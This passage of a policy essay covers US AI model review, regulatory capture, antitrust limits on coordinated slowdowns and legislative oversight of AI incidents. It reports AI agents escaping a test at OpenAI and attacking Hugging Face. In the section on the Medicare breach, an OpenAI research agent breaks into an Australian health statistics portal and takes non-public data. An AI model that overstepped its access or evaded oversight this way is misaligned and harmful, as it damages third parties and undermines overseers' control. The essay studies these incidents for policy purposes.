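**Visibility.** The public could read the first letter to Anthropic because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The review is harder to examine. According to De Mooy, the White House said in early August, when officials were due to finish the review framework, that it would keep the framework secret. The tests may need to stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. But the government has long published the encryption strengths and chip speeds that trigger export controls while classifying how it assesses the danger. It could similarly publish the kinds of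 hacking ability that trigger a review, and how many models it has reviewed, without revealing the tests.

The executive order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. It also does not say when the 30 days begin or what happens when they end, so a company that thinks officials are too slow has no clear deadline to cite. De Mooy proposes a fixed limit after which a company may release its model, unless the government gives written reasons and identifies a law that allows it to block the release. The company could then appeal to another authority. The government would have to act to stop a release, but an overworked reviewer might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

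A president can change this arrangement more easily than Congress can. Congress can replace the review, require it by law or narrow the department's export powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises legislators to consider whether voluntary testing is enough, and notes that the order leaves parts of its own funding unclear. But a president could veto a bill that limits the department's export powers, while the next president could revoke the review with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's order.

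Executive officials gained the most power, because they could decide which models people used and on what terms. The organisations they trusted also gained. De Mooy put the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100 in August and found no published criteria for approval. Early access to a model that is very good at hacking helps a bank or software company find weaknesses in its systems before criminals do, while a small firm or university without contacts in Washington has to wait.

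The AI companies mostly lost independence. By late June, some executives who had supported Trump because he promised to leave the industry alone were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Foreign governments had even less influence. The European Union negotiated with Anthropic for weeks over access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it days later because of Lutnick's letter.

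## Do safety rules protect the largest companies from competition?

Some AI companies ask governments to regulate them, and their critics suspect that they want rules their rivals cannot follow. If the critics are right, a safety law could leave voters with less control over AI, because fewer companies would build it and governments would depend more on each one. Rules could reduce competition in four ways. Compliance can cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. A licensing requirement can keep newcomers out altogether. Established companies can influence the tests and the experts who run them. And a rule can make it impractical to publish a model's weights.

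### What regulatory capture means

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter described the opposite problem, "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens the rules it has to follow. People who warn that AI companies will capture their regulator may therefore fear that the law will be too hard on newcomers or that it will be too lenient on all companies.

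*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. An official who wants to understand a frontier model has to ask people who have built one, and most of them work for a handful of companies. Frontier AI also has three features that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), make capture more likely: the technology changes quickly, the industry knows much more than its regulator, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

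Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists universities, hospitals, law firms and media companies among the groups whose income AI could threaten. A regulator influenced by law firms, for example, might hold back a safe model because it drafts contracts well enough to take business from them.

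### Fixed compliance costs

Suppose every developer must have an annual audit that costs $5 million, whatever the developer's size. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on the audit, while one with $5 billion would spend 0.1%. The smaller company might have to cancel a product to afford the audit.

Legislators can change this result by exempting small companies or by funding the audits through a levy on revenue. The table adds a middle-sized company. The exemption covers companies below $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the heaviest duties in California and New York. The levy is 0.3%, which would raise enough to pay for all three audits.

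| Annual revenue | Every company buys its own audit | Companies below $500 million are exempt | Levy of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million (10%) | Nothing | $150,000 |
| $500 million | $5 million (1%) | $5 million (1%) | $1.5 million |
| $5 billion | $5 million (0.1%) | $5 million (0.1%) | $15 million |

Exempting the smallest companies from audits turns their disadvantage into an advantage. The burden, as a share of revenue, is then heaviest on a company that has just become large enough to need an audit. An exempt company could also build a dangerous model without being audited. The levy to fund audits avoids both problems, but a public body would have to collect the money and hire the auditors.

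Comparing audit costs with revenue can also exaggerate the burden on a company at the frontier. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with just over $50 million in revenue would need an annual audit only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. Three audits at $5 million each would equal 1.5% of that spending. Audits could cost more, and staff time and delays would add to the burden. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, so there is little evidence yet.

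The cost argument fits broad AI laws that cover ordinary businesses better. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In December 2026, he argued that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses, citing age checks and conflicting definitions of AI products (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A small company might well struggle with 50 versions of such rules, but it is unlikely to train a model large enough to fall under state frontier AI laws.

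### Licences that limit entry

Compliance costs make it expensive to enter a market, but a licensing body can turn away even a company that is willing to pay them. For 40 years, American airlines needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board for their routes. According to a column on Townhall, the board never approved a new trunk carrier, an airline for the main long-distance routes. Congress was able to undo the damage by ending the system in 1978, but only after decades.

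In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose licensing for reasons that do not depend on Altman's motives:

1. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper, so the number of people who could do it without a licence keeps growing.
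2. To stop them, governments would have to monitor computing all over the world, and would need the cooperation of countries with little reason to give it.
3. Meanwhile, fewer companies could legally offer models, and more of the world's software would depend on the same ones.
4. A flaw in one of those models would affect every product built on it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend this criticism to "nonproliferation", their term for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They compare the danger of relying on a few AI providers to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They would put more effort into resilience, for example by fixing the software that attackers would target, whichever model they used.

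Their point about shared flaws is a good reason to count the loss of competition as a harm to safety. Their point about enforcement is weaker for the largest training runs, which need data centres that governments can find. Licensing might therefore work at the frontier for a few years, which could help if defenders used the time to make repairs. Resilience also works better against some dangers than others, because a company can release a software patch much faster than a government can develop and distribute a vaccine.

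Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, is more worried about unequal access. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that people who hold a model's weights can retrain it, remove its restrictions and use its full abilities, while everyone else gets a limited version that the owner can withdraw. If models become as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, he says, licence holders would have an enormous advantage over the rest of society. Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development open.

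This argument grows stronger as models become more powerful, but so does the case against giving everyone the weights. Howard's description fits the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos. A law could reduce the inequality by setting public criteria for access and letting rejected applicants appeal, but whoever applied the criteria would still have a great deal of power.

### Influence over tests and experts

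A rule that applies equally to every company can still favour one that helped design the test. If a regulator adopted one developer's internal safety test as the national standard, that developer would already have the staff and software to pass it, while its competitors would still need to acquire both.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* raises this concern about METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But the magazine reports that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

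These connections do not show that METR softened a finding, and its report on the attack embarrassed OpenAI, one of the largest companies in the industry. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so a harsh METR report about Anthropic would be better evidence of independence in this case. The Accenture contract, worth an average of $200 million a year, is a more ordinary conflict of interest.

Companies can also supply the wording of a law. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a draft that Anthropic presented to lawmakers. The draft defined catastrophic risk using the same thresholds for casualties and property damage as the FRONTIER Act. California's SB 53 also uses them, so the match does not prove that Congress copied Anthropic. Cato likes the idea of a clear numerical threshold because it leaves officials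 less room to punish companies they dislike.

### Limits on open-weight models

A law can favour closed models without mentioning open ones. Suppose it required developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models within an hour. A company that ran its model on its own servers could comply, but one that had published the weights could not, however much it spent. Duties to identify users or monitor their requests would have a similar effect. Legislators could limit these duties to copies under the developer's control, but the rule would then not cover the copies that are hardest to stop.

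Customers can switch to an open-weight model if a closed developer raises its prices. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, which would give those companies a commercial reason to welcome restrictions on them.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open-weight models, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted. Three days later it published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban on them. But Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can help a rival catch up cheaply, so stopping it would protect Anthropic's lead as well as its property. The security case is also plausible, because a distilled model may copy the original's abilities without its safeguards.

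Safety and competition therefore conflict most clearly over restrictions on weights. Regulators can exempt a start-up from the cost of an audit, but they cannot let people download a model and also keep it away from everyone who would misuse it.

### Competition without safety rules

Leaving AI companies alone would not necessarily spread power more widely, because power is concentrated partly for reasons that do not depend on safety laws. Vipra and Myers West (2023) argued in *Computational Power and AI*, a report for the AI Now Institute, that the concentration begins with chips and data centres. A start-up usually had to rent computing power from a large cloud company or build on a model from one of that company's partners. The largest university model had used only 1% of the compute of the largest industrial one.

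The report also warned that public spending might not help much. An early plan for the National AI Research Resource would have amounted to buying services from one or a few large cloud providers. Researchers would have gained computing power, but the money would have gone to those same large companies.

In a manifesto in August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued instead for distributing superintelligence widely so that each person could direct it. He warned that governments might become too powerful compared with individuals. Because he expected computing power always to be limited, he proposed that technology companies build much more of it and devote most of it to people's own goals.

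Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, replies in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026) that the companies would still decide who got the computing power. She notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Even an excellent personal agent would stop working if a provider refused to run it. Open weights do not remove this dependence, because a large model still needs expensive hardware.

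Goodman would apply older American rules for railways, telephones and broadcasting to cloud companies. They could have to serve customers without discrimination, including those that compete with their own AI products, and publish how much capacity they control, who gets it and on what terms. Goodman also suggests that new data centres set aside "civic compute credits" for charities, local governments and schools, much as American cable companies had to reserve channels for public use.

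These equal-treatment rules could help a small developer more than cancelling a $5 million audit would, because building a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But they would not make the chips cheap, and a regulator of cloud prices could also come to serve the companies it regulates.

Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also sees a risk in the supply of computing power. In August, he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more concerned that monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze AI developers, or that companies might buy control of a bottleneck. He would enforce competition law when that happens, while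 Goodman wants standing duties that apply before anyone breaks the law.

Critics on the left and right can therefore describe the same concentration but ask for opposite policies. Vipra and Myers West want governments to consider rules that would stop cloud companies from exploiting their position. The American Conservative sees new regulation as the danger, because only rich companies could bear it. A legislator who accepts the general complaint about "Big Tech" still has to choose between these positions, although a government could combine public computing power with light safety rules.

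### An agreement to slow down

Both camps were suspicious when AI companies proposed to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a slower race, but any company that slows alone may lose customers and staff to the others, so each keeps going.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the United States government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the signers included Amodei and employees of newer companies such as Thinking Machines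 (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Willison later gave the total as 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for more than outside evaluators. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and governments to eventually extend those limits to the rest of the world. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the companies might agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into computers at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued. The companies might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

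American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to delay training larger models. The Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable agreements to restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or simply restrict output, as illegal without this weighing. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other not to train a larger model before June, a court might treat the promise the same way. They would face much less legal risk if they paid for safety research together and each chose its own schedule.

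The first agreement might be illegal even if the companies meant well. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and an AI company defending a slowdown would have to make a similar argument.

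Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Ferguson responded that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to protect their position, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, also objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules under a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it also had a commercial interest.

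David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel and questioned METR's independence. Townhall columnist Erick Erickson quotes these remarks to support the charge of regulatory capture. He also says he had Anthropic's Claude write almost all of the column, which is a reason to be cautious about its other details.

Even if Sacks is right about the motive, a company can profit from a rule against a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do when a law requires alarms. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check its evidence and to keep it from drafting the rule alone, but it isn't evidence about whether AI agents can escape a test. Agents did escape one at OpenAI in July, causing considerable harm to another company.

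#### When would a slowdown protect the leaders?

A voluntary slowdown by the leading companies could help their rivals by giving them time to catch up. Who benefits depends on the terms. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on a measure of ability and a competitor's scores 80. If everyone agreed to stop at 100, the competitor could draw level, but if they agreed to improve by no more than 5 points a year, it would stay 20 points behind while the agreement lasted.

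Even the first agreement could benefit the leading companies. They would save money on training and might be able to charge more while customers waited for better models. An official reviewing a proposed agreement should therefore consider its effects on prices and on companies that didn't sign it, as well as on safety.

Competition officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption for ordinary safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under Biden, said the law does not forbid legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who leads the division under Trump, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

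A 2014 antitrust policy statement said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. This is a precedent for AI developers to warn competitors about jailbreaks. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and did not see a need for a waiver to discuss it. Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, but a favourable answer would not prevent a state or a private company from suing.

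An exemption would therefore matter most for an agreement on the pace of development, which is also the kind of coordination most like a cartel. The exemption might not stay narrow. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill while it was still under negotiation. Later that year, on 7 October, Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that other lawmakers worried an exemption would strengthen the largest companies.

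Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself. The companies would then be obeying a public law, and voters could see who had chosen the pace. Amodei wrote that regulation covering every American frontier company would be the most effective method, because it would bind those unwilling to cooperate. This would answer the charge that the companies had formed a private cartel, but it would also bind companies trying to catch up. A law that limited the level of capability, and expired unless Congress renewed it, would protect the leaders less than one that limited every company's rate of improvement.

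### Who lobbied for which laws?

In 2025 and 2026, the largest companies were divided over safety rules, and many fought to weaken or prevent them. If the rules mainly protected these companies, the companies would likely have lobbied for them.

| Measure | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Tech companies supported it, but Amodei opposed it | The Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99 votes to 1 |
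| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it | It became law |
| Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law (2026) | CCIA asked the governor to veto it | The governor signed it |
| Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill (2026) | The White House opposed it | It did not pass |

The Utah bill fits poorly with the theory that safety rules favor large companies. It would have placed its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, requiring them to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Administration officials may have had objections unrelated to competition, but the bill would have imposed few requirements on the smallest developers.

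CCIA has campaigned for federal law to replace state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the group's chief economist estimated this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about growth. A large company can sincerely want one national rule to reduce its costs and also hope that it will be weaker than the state laws.

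Campaign funding shows the same division. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that favours lighter regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's initial commitments were at least five times Anthropic's donation, though both figures are early commitments rather than totals for the whole election.

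The divisions between AI companies follow their business interests fairly closely. Meta has released open-weight models and would lose more than Anthropic from limits on them. Anthropic sells closed models and advertises their safety. These interests don't prove whether the risks are small or large.

Anthropic has also taken some positions that would cost it money. In a follow-up essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposed broad pre-emption and said that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Erickson's column had criticised his first essay for ignoring liability. A company that only wanted to shut out competitors would have less reason to accept 50 sets of state rules and the risk of paying damages. But the first test will be whether Anthropic keeps lobbying for this position when a bill that offers less liability has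 a chance of passing.

### What researchers have found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies might achieve it. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals to the detriment of others. In Carpenter's terms, most of this is corrosive capture.

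Fifteen of the 17 interviewees described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems policymakers thought about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and 9 mentioned control of information. These counts reflect what a small group of informed people had noticed or suspected, so they don't measure how often a company changed a law. The interviews also took place before the large campaign commitments of 2025 and 2026. Still, they suggest that a legislature worried about capture needs its own technical staff at least as much as it needs exemptions for small companies.

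The best evidence of how a real law affects competition comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers. Google and Facebook gained share, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

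Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The law therefore helped the largest companies, but a study that ended after a week would have exaggerated the effect.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect on new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the missing apps may have handled personal data badly, and removing those was one of the law's purposes. It is hard to know how many useful apps Europe lost, because nobody can inspect the ones that developers never made.

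The GDPR applies to small developers as well as large ones, while the American frontier AI laws cover almost no one who makes an app. The GDPR's effect on apps is therefore a better guide to what might happen if legislators lowered their compute thresholds to catch small, efficient models than to the effects of the current laws. Lower thresholds would require many more companies to comply, including some that have never employed a lawyer, and legislators would have to decide how much competition to give up for the extra safety.

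## Can legislators use what monitoring reveals?

Legislators who set or revise AI rules need to know how often and why AI systems get out of control. Most of that information starts in a company's logs, the automatic records of what a system did. Several people or organizations must pass it on before it can influence a vote, and it can be held up at any stage.

### From a log to a law

1. Detection: someone has to find the event. In October 2026, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records for incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The search used around 7,000 graphics chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. Few parliaments could pay for that, even if a company handed over the records.
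2. Company judgment: staff decide whether the event is serious enough to tell outsiders. A law can require them to report it, but only if they can tell what the law covers. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a developer has lost control of a model.
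3. Report to government: the report has to reach an official who understands it and can act on it.
4. Notice to a committee: an agency may keep the report confidential, or wait until it is ready to defend its own conduct. Without a legal duty to inform them, legislators depend on ministers or the press.
5. Hearing: witnesses may stay away, or give answers that nobody on the committee knows enough to challenge.
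6. Law: a bill needs time as well as support. Eleven AI bills cleared the US House Science Committee in July 2026, but Saxena found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. They came from a single draft that would have gone to as many as eight committees.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

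OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The team found it only because the Hugging Face attack had led the company to review old training and test runs. OpenAI then waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It sent an email at 2.42 am to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there did not see the email until the next afternoon, and they confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

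A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October, 110 days after the breach. Apparently nobody in the Australian government knew about the breach for the first 84 of those days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

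#### What could Parliament compel?

The committee had limited power over OpenAI. Australian parliamentary committees can usually summon witnesses and demand documents, but it is hard to enforce a summons against someone in San Francisco. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can fine a corporation at most 25,000 Australian dollars for contempt. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI still sent Kwon to Sydney, probably to repair relations with a government that was considering new rules.

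The committee also had to take some of the evidence on trust. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. The claim may well be true, but the committee had no obvious way to repeat the search.

Parliament got more information from ministers. After a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government released almost 100 pages of messages on 23 November. They revealed the nine-day delay and showed that government staff had worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But the government has not published the full report of its own review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Legislators have the review's 18 recommendations but can't publicly check whether the evidence supports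 them.

#### What changed?

OpenAI changed its practice first. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet activity. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but no law requires OpenAI to keep doing it. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament that reporting was at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

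On 10 November, the government promised that duty and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. It is also considering a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without draft legislation, thresholds or a start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. As announced, companies would notify the government of incidents, so if members of Parliament want to hear about serious ones directly, they will need to write that into the bill.

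### Incident reports to Congress

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require officials to pass incident reports on to legislators. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it in June. A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary if its model tried to evade human oversight, resist shutdown or get into a system without permission. The developer would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The Secretary would then have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing, and within 30 days otherwise.

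If this bill had been law and had covered the model behind the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 19 August, because it knew of it by 12 August. If the Secretary had received the report on 19 August and thought the danger was continuing, the Secretary would have had to tell Congress by 21 August. Otherwise, the Secretary could have waited until 18 September to tell Congress, eight days after OpenAI actually told Australia. The bill would not have required anyone to tell Services Australia, the agency that could fix the flaw.

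The Secretary would inform ten people: the Speaker of the House, the majority leader of the Senate, the minority leader of each chamber, and the chairs of six committees. Eight of the ten would belong to the majority party in their chamber. American law on covert intelligence operations also allows the president to brief a small group, but that group includes the senior minority members of the intelligence committees. Adding the senior minority members of all six committees to Moran's list would make it harder for a majority to ignore a report that embarrassed a president of its own party.

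#### Secrecy and limits on use

The bill requires the Secretary to protect classified information and exempts the reports from public disclosure laws. The Secretary must inform the leaders "of each such report", but the bill does not specify how much detail to give them. Members of Congress who see classified findings generally can't discuss them in public, and can share them only with staff who have security clearances. A committee chair might therefore learn that a model had tried to copy itself out of a laboratory, but be unable to tell other members why they should vote for a new law. Publishing the number and type of reports each year would help, but the bill does not require it.

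Governments also could not use the reports to regulate the developer or penalise it for the incident itself, but they could use them to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. The restriction encourages companies to be frank, but it could stop an agency from tightening its rules after a run of similar failures. Congress could still pass a new law, which makes it more important that enough members know about the problem. According to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Moran's bill had one sponsor and went to a House committee on 25 June.

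A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would also give Congress test results. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the U.S. Senate's text of the bill, the programme is meant to help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. The department could propose options as drastic as nationalisation, but Congress would decide whether to adopt them.

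### Who can explain the findings?

A legislator who receives a report about an AI agent still has to judge how serious it is. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff often come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Congress cannot match the salaries AI companies pay their experts. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how company briefings supply the missing knowledge. These briefings can be accurate and still leave out whatever would hurt the company.

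Independent experts also need computing power to test a model, and often depend on the model's developer to provide it. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law writes in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack without pay or access to all the relevant files, using $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided for its models. He says that outsiders still do not know how far the hack reached into OpenAI's own systems. If a committee called METR as an expert witness, METR could not answer questions about files it had not seen.

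#### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. The office produced about 750 reports. Committee leaders requested them, and a board of about a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. This gave both parties a common set of facts to argue from. Congress closed the office in 1995, when Newt Gingrich was leading a campaign for smaller government.

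The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. In 2025, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying, though not all of it concerned AI. Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a modern replacement would cost closer to $100 million. That is very little for the federal government, but voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for a new office.

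Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing", but not a full replacement. Fellowships also place technologists in congressional offices, although critics say too many of these programmes have industry links. Germany kept its own parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's launch, so such an office can work quickly enough to be useful.

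#### The UK AI Security Institute and Parliament

Britain's AI Security Institute can test frontier models itself, which these offices mostly cannot do. The government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete for specialists. But ministers created it without an act of Parliament, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Members of Parliament can read what it publishes, and a select committee can question its officials or the responsible minister. Members can't direct its work, though, and might not know to ask about a finding it kept confidential.

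The American equivalent, CAISI, is also inside the government and works for the Commerce Secretary. Such an institute can help ministers act quickly, but it gives legislators little help when they suspect ministers of hiding something, so legislators need their own advisers. Congress could ask the GAO, which already has a legal right to examine agencies' records, to compare what CAISI found with what the Commerce Department told legislators. This would not require a second testing laboratory, but it would work only if the GAO had people who could understand the tests.

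### Which legislature decides?

Even well-informed legislators may lack the power to act. If Congress pre-empted state law on AI safety, California's legislators could not respond to an alarming incident with a stricter rule.

President Trump first tried to restrain the states without Congress, after the Senate had rejected a broad federal ban on state AI laws. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some funding under a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The order could put pressure on states but not repeal their laws. By June, this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

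Later proposals in Congress were narrower. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes one from Senator Marsha Blackburn and another from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Obernolte and Trahan then put part of their proposal into the FRONTIER Act. The latest proposal is an outline for the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

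| Proposal | What states could still do |
|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft (March 2026) | Keep any law that does not conflict with the federal one |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Regulate how people use AI, but not how companies develop it, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Regulate the use of AI, but add no duties on audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk |
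| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Keep or pass stricter laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Keep or pass stricter laws |

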